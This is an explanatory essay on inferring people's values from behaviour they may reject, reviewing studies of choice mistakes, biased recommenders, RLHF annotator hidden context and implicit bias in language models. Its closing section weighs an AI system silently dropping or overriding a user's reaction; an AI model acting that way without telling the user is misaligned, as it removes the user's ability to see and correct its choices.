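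Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argued in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour can make values easier to infer. In one of their examples, a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards on offer, so an observer can't tell from their route which reward is larger. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is. This works only if the observer has modelled the irrationality correctly, and in the manager's case, the dispute is over which model is correct.

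### Comparing actions with approval

One reader suggested to Armstrong comparing what people do with what they approve of. This assumes that the same preferences and beliefs lie behind both, but that different biases affect each. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences. On that assumption, whatever differs between action and approval is probably bias. The method would still need some labelled examples of biases, but perhaps fewer than a system that learned from behaviour alone.

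Suppose the manager's choices give men a bonus of 0.49 points, and her ratings of hiring decisions give them none. A system that compared the two would attribute the whole 0.49 to bias. This is the answer she would want, and it relies on evidence that her choices don't contain.

The method misses any bias that affects both her decisions and her ratings of them. If she rates decisions one at a time, the lean may shape the criteria she uses, as Murray's account of hijacked reasoning suggests. If her ratings give men a bonus of 0.40, the system finds a bias of only 0.09 and treats the other 0.40 as something she wants. Rating a year of decisions together would probably work better, since that was how she first noticed the lean.

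The comparison also doesn't show whether the action or the approval is closer to what the person values. The manager who privately trusts men more but expresses dismay to her colleague would show the same 0.49 gap, and so would anyone who reports the values their employer expects. Huck disapproves of protecting Jim, so the system would classify his loyalty as a bias.

Approval may not be stable enough to serve as a standard, either. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators who compared answers for AI training didn't notice when the answer they chose was swapped for another, an effect called choice blindness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that annotators' responses often represent no real preference. If the manager is like these annotators, she might sincerely defend a decision she never made. Among other remedies, *Aligning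 to Illusions* recommends that people state their criteria before they commit to an answer, much as Barron and colleagues advise employers to do.

### Letting people revise their choices

Another way to find out whether someone regards a choice as a mistake is to show them what is wrong with it and let them change it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students, using six rules of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which of the two you pick.

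Participants first decided, for each rule, whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Their payment could depend on this decision, so they had a reason to accept only rules they wanted to follow. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, they saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

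About 85% accepted each rule, compared with about 10% for deliberately absurd opposites, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. But accepting a rule didn't make people better at following it. People broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The table shows what participants did about the conflicts. It leaves out the few cases in which they changed something else.

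| Rule they had accepted | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The absurd opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

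Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person would not stand by it once they understood the rule and what it implied. By this standard, nearly half of the violations were mistaken choices, and another 13% were mistakes about which rule to accept. People who see that they have violated transitivity by choosing in a circle usually want to change their choices, which matters for anyone who hopes to learn from circular choices.

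The last two rows are a reason for caution, because some revisions may reflect deference to a rule on the screen more than considered judgement. Among 500 people online, those who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Independence is the hardest of the rules to understand, and the online participants may have paid less attention. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%).

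*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this design, which first teaches people the rules in the abstract, with a newer one by Humphrey and Kruse that confronts people directly. It describes both as involving some "education" or "preaching". If the teaching persuades people, their revisions don't show they wanted to follow the rules all along.

A version for the manager might use the rule that sex shouldn't decide between equally qualified candidates. Her choices don't conflict with this rule the way circular choices conflict with transitivity. If she picks the man in 62 of 100 equal pairs, about 12 of those choices go beyond an even split, but nothing shows which 12, so she can reject the pattern and still have no particular decision to revise.

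Social pressure is also much stronger here, because far more people would be embarrassed to reject equal treatment than to reject independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck used the absurd opposite rules to check whether participants would accept any rule they were shown. An opposite rule such as "choose the man" would be a poor check, because a manager who privately agreed with it would probably still reject it.

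Asking people to give up a real decision is a more promising part of the design. An employer could privately offer to let the manager choose between equally qualified candidates by coin toss. A manager who wants to be rid of her tendency to choose men has a reason to accept, while one who secretly prefers men has a reason to refuse. A refusal would be harder to interpret than an acceptance, since people generally dislike having choices made for them.

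### Asking other people

If the manager's testimony is unreliable, a designer might ask other people what she values. People routinely infer what others like from what they choose. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. Participants treated taking one sweet of type X when four other types were available as strong evidence of a liking for X, and taking X along with three other sweets when the alternative was a single sweet as weak evidence.

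A model that inverted the noisy-choice formula predicted these rankings well. Observers who knew only the manager's choices would therefore probably conclude, as the standard algorithm does, that she prefers men. To infer anything more, they would have to use what they know about her or about people in general.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) studied what observers conclude when they also know that a person rejects their own reaction. About half of the 54 participants read about a man who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. The rest read about a man who believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. This second story was loosely based on Huckleberry Finn. Both men wish they could stop feeling the pull.

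Participants rated whether each man "actually values" what he is drawn to, despite his conscious beliefs, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average rating was 4.41 for the man drawn to equality and 6.63 for the man drawn to discrimination. Participants were also more willing to say that the man's "true self", the person he is deep down, drew him towards equality (4.07) than towards discrimination (5.63). Their ratings of how much his feelings and his beliefs drew him didn't differ significantly between the stories. So the two men had the same kind of conflict, and participants attributed different values to them because one was drawn to something good and the other to something bad.

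An earlier study that Newman and colleagues describe suggests that people rely on their own idea of good when they judge what belongs to someone's true self. Some participants read about a man who felt distaste for gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the disapproving belief wasn't. Conservatives tended to say the reverse.

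The pattern extends to judgments about weakness of will. In one story, a contract killer decides to quit but then kills for money. In another, he decides to carry on but is swayed by the feeling that killing is wrong. Across these stories and similar ones about a robber, participants rated the first kind of lapse as much more weak-willed (5.73 out of 9) than the second (2.74), although both went against the character's own decision.

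In an experiment on praise and blame, Newman and colleagues also asked whether the person in the story wanted to have the impulse, which is close to Frankfurt's test for endorsement. The answers did not account for the difference between judgements of good and bad impulses, but beliefs about the true self did. That difference was only marginally significant (p = .08).

The evidence that beliefs about a true self cause the judgements about values is weaker. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the two together, so the judgements could instead be shaping the beliefs. In the last experiment, they told 570 people that a man was good or evil deep down. This affected judgements overall, but it shifted judgements of whether he valued discrimination by only 0.10 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero with roughly 140 people judging that story. The finding that observers'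 morals affect the values they attribute is better supported, because it comes from comparing the stories themselves and had appeared in earlier research.

That finding is a problem for anyone who trains a system on such labels. If a developer asks whether a man's disapproval of homosexuality is one of his values, a mostly liberal panel will tend to say no and a mostly conservative panel will tend to say yes. Collecting more labels would estimate the panel's opinion more precisely but reveal nothing more about the man. Checking whether labellers agree, a common test of quality, would not expose the problem, because people who share a morality will agree.

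A panel that believed in equal treatment would probably label the manager's lean a bias, and in her case that would be correct. But it might well give the same label to a manager who was content with her lean. When Newman and colleagues described people who were satisfied with immoral lives, participants were more inclined to say that these people felt differently deep down (5.35 out of 7, compared with 3.93 for people living good lives). A designer may have strong moral reasons to stop an assistant from discriminating on behalf of either manager, but those reasons don't make the second manager's preference an error, so labeling it a bias would be inaccurate.

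Evans and colleagues used people's inferences as the standard for judging their algorithm, and said that finding another standard was a priority for future work. The need for one is much greater for prejudice than for their stories about doughnuts, which gave observers little to disapprove of.

### Training and modelling the people who give feedback

Developers can try to get people to answer the way a model assumes, instead of correcting the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for every coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

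People might compare two clips of a vehicle by partial return, the total points scored within each clip, or by regret, the points lost by straying from the best route. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin gains one. In the first clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and in the second it makes three moves straight towards the goal. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3, so someone judging by partial return picks the first. But the first clip leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second, a net loss of four points after counting the coins, so someone judging by regret picks the second. A system designed for the wrong method will lead to the wrong conclusion about what the person prefers.

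Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards the measure shown, and training them to calculate either measure had a similar effect. Training in one game carried over to judging clips from another for partial return but not for regret, which is more tiring to work out. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers significantly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" didn't shift them significantly towards regret. Each condition had only nine or ten participants, except in the experiment that displayed the scores.

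Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. They could check whether a system had learned the right rewards because they had taught participants what everything in the game was worth. A developer can't check the manager's values this way, because nobody assigned them to her. If the developer trained her to compare candidates strictly by the firm's points, her answers might stop favouring men. But the same training might also change the answers of a manager who wanted to favour men, so the cleaner data would reflect the developer's decision that the lean shouldn't count.

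Asking people more than one question could reveal more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different methods, because each contains information the other lacks. Partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was unwise. The manager could say which candidate she would rather hire and, separately, which is better qualified. Any consistent gap between her answers would show where the lean is, though she would still have to say whether she wanted it.

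Annotators' answers also depend on what they believe about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge, which is the better route only if the car will drive it well. The paper's model therefore assumes that people judge each action by how well they expect the system to perform afterwards, rather than by how well a perfect system would perform.

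To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed some participants a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and others a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only the answers participants were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = .015), although neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

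The researchers assigned the videos at random, so there is no reason to expect that the groups' values differed beforehand. A system that ignored beliefs would still conclude that the people who saw the crash cared more about safety. A firm could run a similar experiment on hiring by giving a randomly chosen half of its managers accurate evidence about how well its female engineers perform. If those managers then favoured men less than the other managers did, the tendency to favour men was probably based partly on a belief. If they didn't, the tendency could still be a bias rather than a preference, because the warnings in Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues' experiments did not remove a bias that cost participants money.

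### Fast answers and second thoughts

How long someone takes to choose is another source of evidence, and a cheap one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on the finding that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same idea to adapt to people whom a system hasn't met before. Both rely on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person's leaning wanders at random while the difference in reward pulls it steadily towards the better option:

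S(t) = (R₁ − R₀) · t + B(t)

S(t) is the person's leaning after time t, and B(t) is the random part. In the 2026 version, the person chooses option 1 when S reaches ½ and option 0 when it reaches −½. Dividing the average final value of S by the average time taken then gives the difference in reward.

When the manager picks the man in 62% of equal pairs, the average final value is 0.62 × ½ − 0.38 × ½ = 0.12. If she takes 0.245 units of time on average, the estimated difference is 0.12/0.245, or 0.49, the same as before. But if she still picks the man in 62% of pairs and takes half the time, the estimate doubles to 0.98.

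Speed is a poor measure of preference strength for unendorsed reactions, which can be fast because they are automatic. The method would treat a snap judgement in a man's favour as a strong preference. If the manager caught herself, reread both files and picked the woman, it would treat her choice as a weak preference because it took longer. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online data are ambiguous in a similar way. People who changed their choices to fit independence first clicked after 28 seconds on average, while those who gave up the rule took 41 seconds. The faster group may have had stronger preferences, or the slower group may have been confused.

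Other methods give more weight to judgments people make after reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the view that people often form preferences by reflecting, and uses a language model to guide them through a conversation about what they value. Researchers could test what this reflection changes by having people judge the same pairs quickly, then again after the conversation. The result for the manager would depend on what the conversation covered. If it covered only one pair of files, she might just find better reasons for the choice she had already made.

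*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a system learns from a person's choices, states its three main conclusions in plain language, and lets the person affirm or remove each one. If "you favour men when candidates are close" appeared on the manager's list, she could remove it. She would be judging the pattern rather than a single decision, much as she did when her colleague showed her the record.

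The experiment compares models that use this extra feedback with models that learn from choices alone, partly by asking participants how accurately each model predicts a choice. Accurate prediction would be the wrong test for the manager, because she would probably still pick men in close cases for some time after removing that line, and the model that kept it would predict her choices better.

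## What happens when systems are trained on automatic behaviour?

Few systems give people a list of conclusions to correct. Recommender systems, which rank posts, films and products online, learn mostly from what users click, watch and skip, and designers commonly judge them by how well they predict this behaviour. Users often make these choices in a second or two. If haste strengthens reactions that people reject, a system trained on hasty choices should learn more of those reactions than one trained on careful choices.

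Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Automating Automaticity* with experiments on film choices and audits of Facebook. Several of the algorithms they studied favoured people from the user's own group, even where users' choices or ratings showed no clear sign of this preference. The evidence that haste caused it is much weaker.

### A model of hurried clicks

In the model behind the study, users discount posts by members of other groups, and discount them more when choosing quickly:

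P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u · (1 − b · g)))

Here u is how much the user values the post, and g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The discount b is larger for fast choices than for slow ones. Suppose u is 1, and b is 0.2 for slow choices and 0.5 for fast ones. The user clicks on an own-group post 73% of the time at either speed, but clicks on an equally valued out-group post 69% of the time in slow choices and 62% in fast ones. A system that ranks posts by clicks will therefore put the own-group post first, and the gap will be wider if the clicks were fast.

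The formula gives the wrong result when the click rate is below 50%, because u is then negative and discounting a negative number brings it closer to zero. If u is −1.5 and b is 0.5, the formula predicts that the user clicks on 18% of own-group posts and 32% of out-group posts, which is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues intended. Choices were also rare in their experiments, where participants chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw. A fixed bonus for own-group posts, like the one for men in the separate-component model of the manager, avoids the problem and still predicts a larger gap under time pressure.

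### Choosing films in a hurry

In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. Every film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the films couldn't explain a preference for some reviewers over others. They gave some participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty of time. They gave the rest five minutes, warned them that this was not much, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

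Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer belonged to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. They chose about 18% of the films with out-group reviewers. In a regression in the same paper, the effect for unhurried participants was 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The difference between the two conditions was 2.1 points, which is statistically significant.

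A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the effect of haste. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points for unhurried participants and 0.5 for rushed ones, and neither was significant. These estimates are imprecise, partly because a reviewer counted as own-group if either race or gender matched, which left only women with names that didn't sound white in a white man's out-group. If we weight the two experiments' estimates by their precision, haste adds about 1.1 points to the own-group advantage, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 2.6. So haste may have had no effect on this task, or one as large as the first experiment suggested.

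The time pressure was also mild. In the first experiment, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and unhurried ones 5.7, so the typical rushed participant had time to spare. A later registration under the same title, Agan's *Automating Automaticity* (2025), describes two new experiments with 1,600 white men each, one of which gives rushed participants only one minute. It listed no results as of March 2026. Each experiment is large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, but could easily miss one of 1.1. The original study was still a working paper in December 2025, when the National Bureau of Economic Research listed no journal version.

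Even if haste reliably made participants rely more on reviewers' names, that wouldn't establish that they disapproved of doing so. Tastes in film differ somewhat by race and gender, so a reviewer's name may carry a little information about whether someone will enjoy the film. Agan and colleagues reply that the name would then matter to unhurried participants as well. But people with time to read the reviews have less need of a crude cue, so it might be sensible to rely on names more when rushed. The closing questionnaire didn't ask participants whether they approved of being influenced by names.

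### How a ranking enlarges a small lean

Agan and colleagues next used the choices from each experiment to train two recommenders, one on rushed and one on unhurried choices. The recommenders learned from 70% of the participants and then ranked films for the rest. Their inputs included the film's rating, whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and reviewer.

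| Own-group advantage | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Experiment 1, recommender's ranking | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, people's choices | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2, recommender's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

All four recommenders favoured own-group reviewers by a statistically significant margin. This includes the two that learned from the men in the second experiment, whose preference for their own group was too small to detect.

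Averaging helps explain how this can happen. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, own-group posts have an average click rate of 51% and out-group posts 50%. Individual posts vary around these averages by about one percentage point because of features the system can observe, and by about five because of features it can't. If we draw one post from each group at random, the own-group post has the higher click rate about 56% of the time. But the system predicts click rates from observable features alone, which removes most of the variation and leaves the one-point gap, so the own-group post gets the higher prediction about 76% of the time. Ranking then keeps only the order of the predictions, and a one-point gap can move a post several places.

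Averaging also makes the gap easier to detect. With 500 simulated posts, a test for a difference between the groups gave an average p-value of .122 for the clicks and .015 for the predictions. The lower p-value isn't stronger evidence that people are biased, because the system estimates the gap from the same noisy clicks. If that estimate is wrong, every prediction repeats the error, so a chance difference between the groups in the training data can become a consistent difference in the ranking.

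The researchers describe only one recommender for each set of choices, so their significance tests don't show how much the rankings would change with different training participants. Chance might therefore explain the odd result in the second experiment, where the recommender trained on rushed choices leaned further although rushed participants did not. Or haste may have weakened other patterns, such as a preference for highly rated films, so that more of what the system could predict depended on the reviewer's group. In either case, the people whose posts or reviews drop down the list lose out.

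Pooling people's behaviour spreads a bias as well as enlarging it. If some users are biased and others aren't, a system that combines their clicks can rank out-group posts lower for all of them. An assistant trained on the decisions of every manager in a firm might favour men even when it works for a manager who doesn't.

A third experiment tested how people respond to a ranking that favours their own group. All 757 participants were white men in the rushed condition. Half saw the films in random order, and the other half saw them in an order chosen by the recommender trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. That recommender ranked own-group films 8.3 places higher, about the same boost it gave to a participant's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in people's choices was 0.8 points with the random order and 3.5 points larger with the recommender's order. Part of the increase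 probably came from people picking whatever was near the top, and those who saw the recommender's order had also read that it reflected what they would like most. A platform that retrained its system on these choices without correcting for position would find a much stronger own-group bias than the participants began with.

### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms in 2020 to see whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory: News Feed, which orders friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they gave more thought to friend suggestions than to posts, although the difference on a combined measure was modest (0.22 standard deviations). If automatic behaviour produces biased algorithms, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

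In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. They rated each post that came from a person on a scale from 1 to 7 for how much they wanted to see it, and an interviewer recorded the poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. A rise of one standard deviation in the user's rating corresponded to a placement 1.69 places higher. Users rated posts by people of their own race and of other races about equally, so the difference in ranking did not match their stated preferences.

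436 of these users also went through their friend suggestions, where the researchers found no own-group advantage. The estimate was −0.24 places, and the 95% interval excluded any advantage above 0.19. But the sample was young, mostly female and about 40% Asian. When the researchers reweighted it to resemble the American population, the friend-suggestion estimate rose to 0.35 places, with an interval reaching about 1.2. The News Feed estimate stayed at 1.19, so the contrast between the two algorithms is less certain for Americans in general than for the study's participants.

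In India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims in a sample of 198 users. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The estimate for friend suggestions was 0.15, but its interval extended to 0.84, so the Indian data don't clearly show that the two algorithms differ.

Even if they do differ, haste may not be the reason. Facebook's algorithms use information that the researchers couldn't see, and News Feed may promote posts by close friends, who are more often of the user's own race. Agan and colleagues partly checked this by separating out family members, and the own-group advantage among everyone else was still 1.16 places. But friends who aren't relatives also vary in closeness. The two comparisons also hold different things constant. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they rated only how familiar the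 person was, and people don't want to befriend everyone they know.

Users may also have adjusted their ratings to appear unprejudiced. This is less likely because they didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. Agan and colleagues give two further arguments, neither of them strong. They say that hiding a bias would have required a running tally of ratings for each group, but users could have hidden it by rating each out-group post a little generously. They also say that users should then have adjusted their answers about friend suggestions too, but that question was about familiarity, which gives people little reason to adjust their answers.

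The audits are good evidence that News Feed's order departed from users' stated wishes. They also provide some direct evidence about behaviour, but it only suggests that automatic behaviour was the cause. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds, and 59.9% of those they had recently liked or commented on. This rise looks like a growing preference for the user's own group. But about 60% of all recorded posts by people came from that group, and users rated the two groups' posts about equally. Their favourites should therefore have been about 60% own-group too, unless the percentages count different sets of posts.

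### Long sessions and unhappy users

Favouring one's own group is only one way that quick choices can differ from considered ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person who keeps scrolling when they would rather stop. In their model, even a company that only wants to benefit its users can make them worse off, because it observes how long they stay but not how much they benefit.

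The model divides the user into two systems. System 2 is deliberate and decides whether to open the app at all. It gets an average value v from each item but gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, an item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another crisp. The expected benefit of a session to system 2, S, and its expected length in items, T, are

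S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both equations, the first term covers the items system 2 wants, and the second covers the extra items the user consumes on impulse. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows results when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
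| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that measured only session length couldn't tell a user who gains nothing from one who gains 10. If it could change only moreishness, maximising session length would reduce the user's benefit to exactly zero. Increasing moreishness any further would make the user quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

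Moreish content isn't always bad for users, since it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. The benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p rises to 0.5, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.9. A longer session can therefore be good or bad for the user, depending on the kind of content that produced it.

In this separate-component model, Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Joe, who chose between cake and fruit and saw a place for spontaneity, might not agree that his unplanned half hour of videos was worth nothing. The model does identify a useful kind of evidence, though. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so when someone scrolls for hours and then deletes it, we learn something about system 2's preferences that we couldn't learn from the length of their sessions.

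A company that monitors only what its users do can also miss how its feed affects them. A team led by William Brady built an engagement-driven feed for the social network Bluesky, using strategies like those of X, Facebook and TikTok. According to Northwestern University (2026), people who used this feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

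### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that clicking, scrolling and hiring all raise. The designer wants to know about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's judgement, but the data record only behaviour. Inferring the mental state from the behaviour requires a psychological model, just as a submarine's crew using sonar needs physics to convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance.

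Their main example is a "smart pantry" that orders food according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because these disappear quickly, the pantry orders larger bags, which he also eats. Its predictions of what he will eat may be excellent, and a longer record would improve them, but that record would not help it learn that he wants the bags to be small.

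Inversion problems also arise when a system learns from experts. Developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train the system on radiologists' diagnoses, although they want it to learn the radiologists' expertise. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A system trained on these diagnoses also learns from the ones radiologists made when they were tired. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

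The X-ray case is easier than the manager's because a patient either has a disease or doesn't, whatever the radiologist says. Follow-up tests can often show which diagnoses were wrong, although some also involve human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that no such test exists for preferences. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. This definition works well for Doritos, but it could give the wrong answer for Huckleberry Finn, who on reflection thought he should turn Jim in.

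A psychological model therefore still requires normative assumptions, as well as empirical ones. Comparing quick actions such as clicks with slower ones such as comments can show how a bias changes with speed within the range the platform observes, but the designer must assume how the trend extends to fully considered choices. Two of the same researchers later suggested in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) that algorithms could act as thought partners, helping people reach considered judgements themselves.

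### Quick reactions in preference data

Developers of language models face an inversion problem when they train on people's comparisons of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's income, the instructions they received, some form of irrationality, and whether they read both answers properly or skimmed them.

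Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method handles hidden context according to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the alternatives, and the reward model ranks answers in order of Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

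Suppose annotators compare a short correct answer, a correct answer padded to twice the length, and a long answer that is confident but wrong. In 60% of comparisons they read carefully and rank the answers in that order. In the other 40% they skim, are impressed by length, and rank the padded answer first, the wrong one second and the short one last.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats padded | Beats wrong | Average |
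|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Padded and correct | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long and wrong | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The padded answer gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the wrong answer, even though annotators prefer the short answer in 60% of direct comparisons and whenever they read carefully. If the developer removed the wrong answer from the set, the short answer would get the highest reward. A quick reaction that affects a minority of judgements can therefore decide what the model learns to write, depending on which other answers are in the data.

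In this example, the careful readings are clearly better because the padding adds nothing. Real annotators who favour long or confident answers might be skimming, or they might want more detail and a clear recommendation. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, which can show that hidden context is affecting the data. Here, it could show that judgements of the short answer are divided, but not which of those judgements the annotators would stand by.

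### Models that reject stereotypes and repeat them

Language models also learn from ordinary writing, which contains both stereotypes and condemnations of them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) surveys research on models that do very well on direct tests for bias but still show bias on indirect ones. For example, a model might reject the suggestion that men are better leaders, then favour men when choosing between candidates for a leadership position.

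To test a model indirectly, some researchers adapt the IAT by giving the model a list of words and asking it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. Others ask the model for a piece of writing and examine how it describes people. In one pair of reference letters for students at the same university, the model praised Kelly's interpersonal skills and called Joseph "a natural leader". Each letter would look unobjectionable by itself, so a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them. The studies in the survey tested older models, so they don't show how strong the pattern is in current ones.

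Lin and Li describe these biases as unconscious and automatic, like those of people who strive to be impartial, but the comparison is loose. The human IAT infers an automatic association from response times, while the tests of language models measure which words a model pairs or how closely it represents them. More importantly, a model's rejection of a stereotype isn't clearly a considered judgement about its own behaviour. Developers train models to avoid biased answers, and this training may work better for direct questions than for tasks such as writing references. If so, rejecting the stereotype and writing a biased reference could both be learned responses to different requests, and there would be no reason to regard either as the model's real view.

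However one describes the model, the manager would have a practical problem if she used it to draft her shortlists. Any bias it had learned from other people's writing could add to any it had learned from her decisions. Asking it whether it treats men and women equally would tell her very little. She would learn more by giving it the same applications twice, with the men's and women's names swapped, and comparing the shortlists.

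## How should an AI system act on a reaction its user rejects?

Suppose the test with swapped names shows that the manager's shortlists favour men, and she says again that she doesn't want this. The system could follow the bias anyway, leave it out of the ranking without telling her, let her considered disapproval override it, ask her what to do, or help her overcome it. Any of these policies can go wrong if the system has misread her, and the harm may fall on other people, such as the candidates.

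A different user reads political posts every evening. The ones that infuriate him hold his attention longest, and he says he wishes they didn't. A feed that learns from his clicks will show him more of these posts. Facebook's News Feed similarly departed from what its users said they wanted to see.

### Who pays for a mistake?

A system could act on a reaction that the person really does reject, or it could suppress something they value. The manager's record might lean towards men because she values experience on building sites, which more men than women have and which the firm's points leave out. The reader's anger might prompt him to write to his representative about things that deserve it.

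| Policy | If it misreads the manager, the cost falls on | If it misreads the reader, the cost falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the reaction | Women who should have ranked higher | The reader, who loses his evenings |
| Leave it out silently | The manager, who loses candidates with site experience | The reader, who misses news he would want to act on |
| Let disapproval veto it | The manager, if she disowned the lean out of embarrassment; women, if she hasn't noticed it | The reader, and anyone his anger would have led him to help |
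| Ask | Women, if she talks herself into keeping the lean | The reader, if the question comes mid-craving |
| Help the person change | The manager, who may stop valuing site experience at all | The reader, who may stop caring about real injustices |

Letting users veto their own reactions can do harm when their judgement is mistaken. Huckleberry Finn believed that helping Jim escape slavery was wrong, so he would have vetoed the loyalty that stopped him from turning Jim in, and Jim would have been returned to slavery. If the system instead leaves a reaction out without telling the user, nobody will know to correct it when that was a mistake.

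Helping someone change carries the most lasting risk. If a calmer feed makes the reader calmer, he may approve of the result only because the feed has changed him. Tan and colleagues note that avoiding undesirable shifts would require distinguishing legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, and that there is no obvious way to do this.

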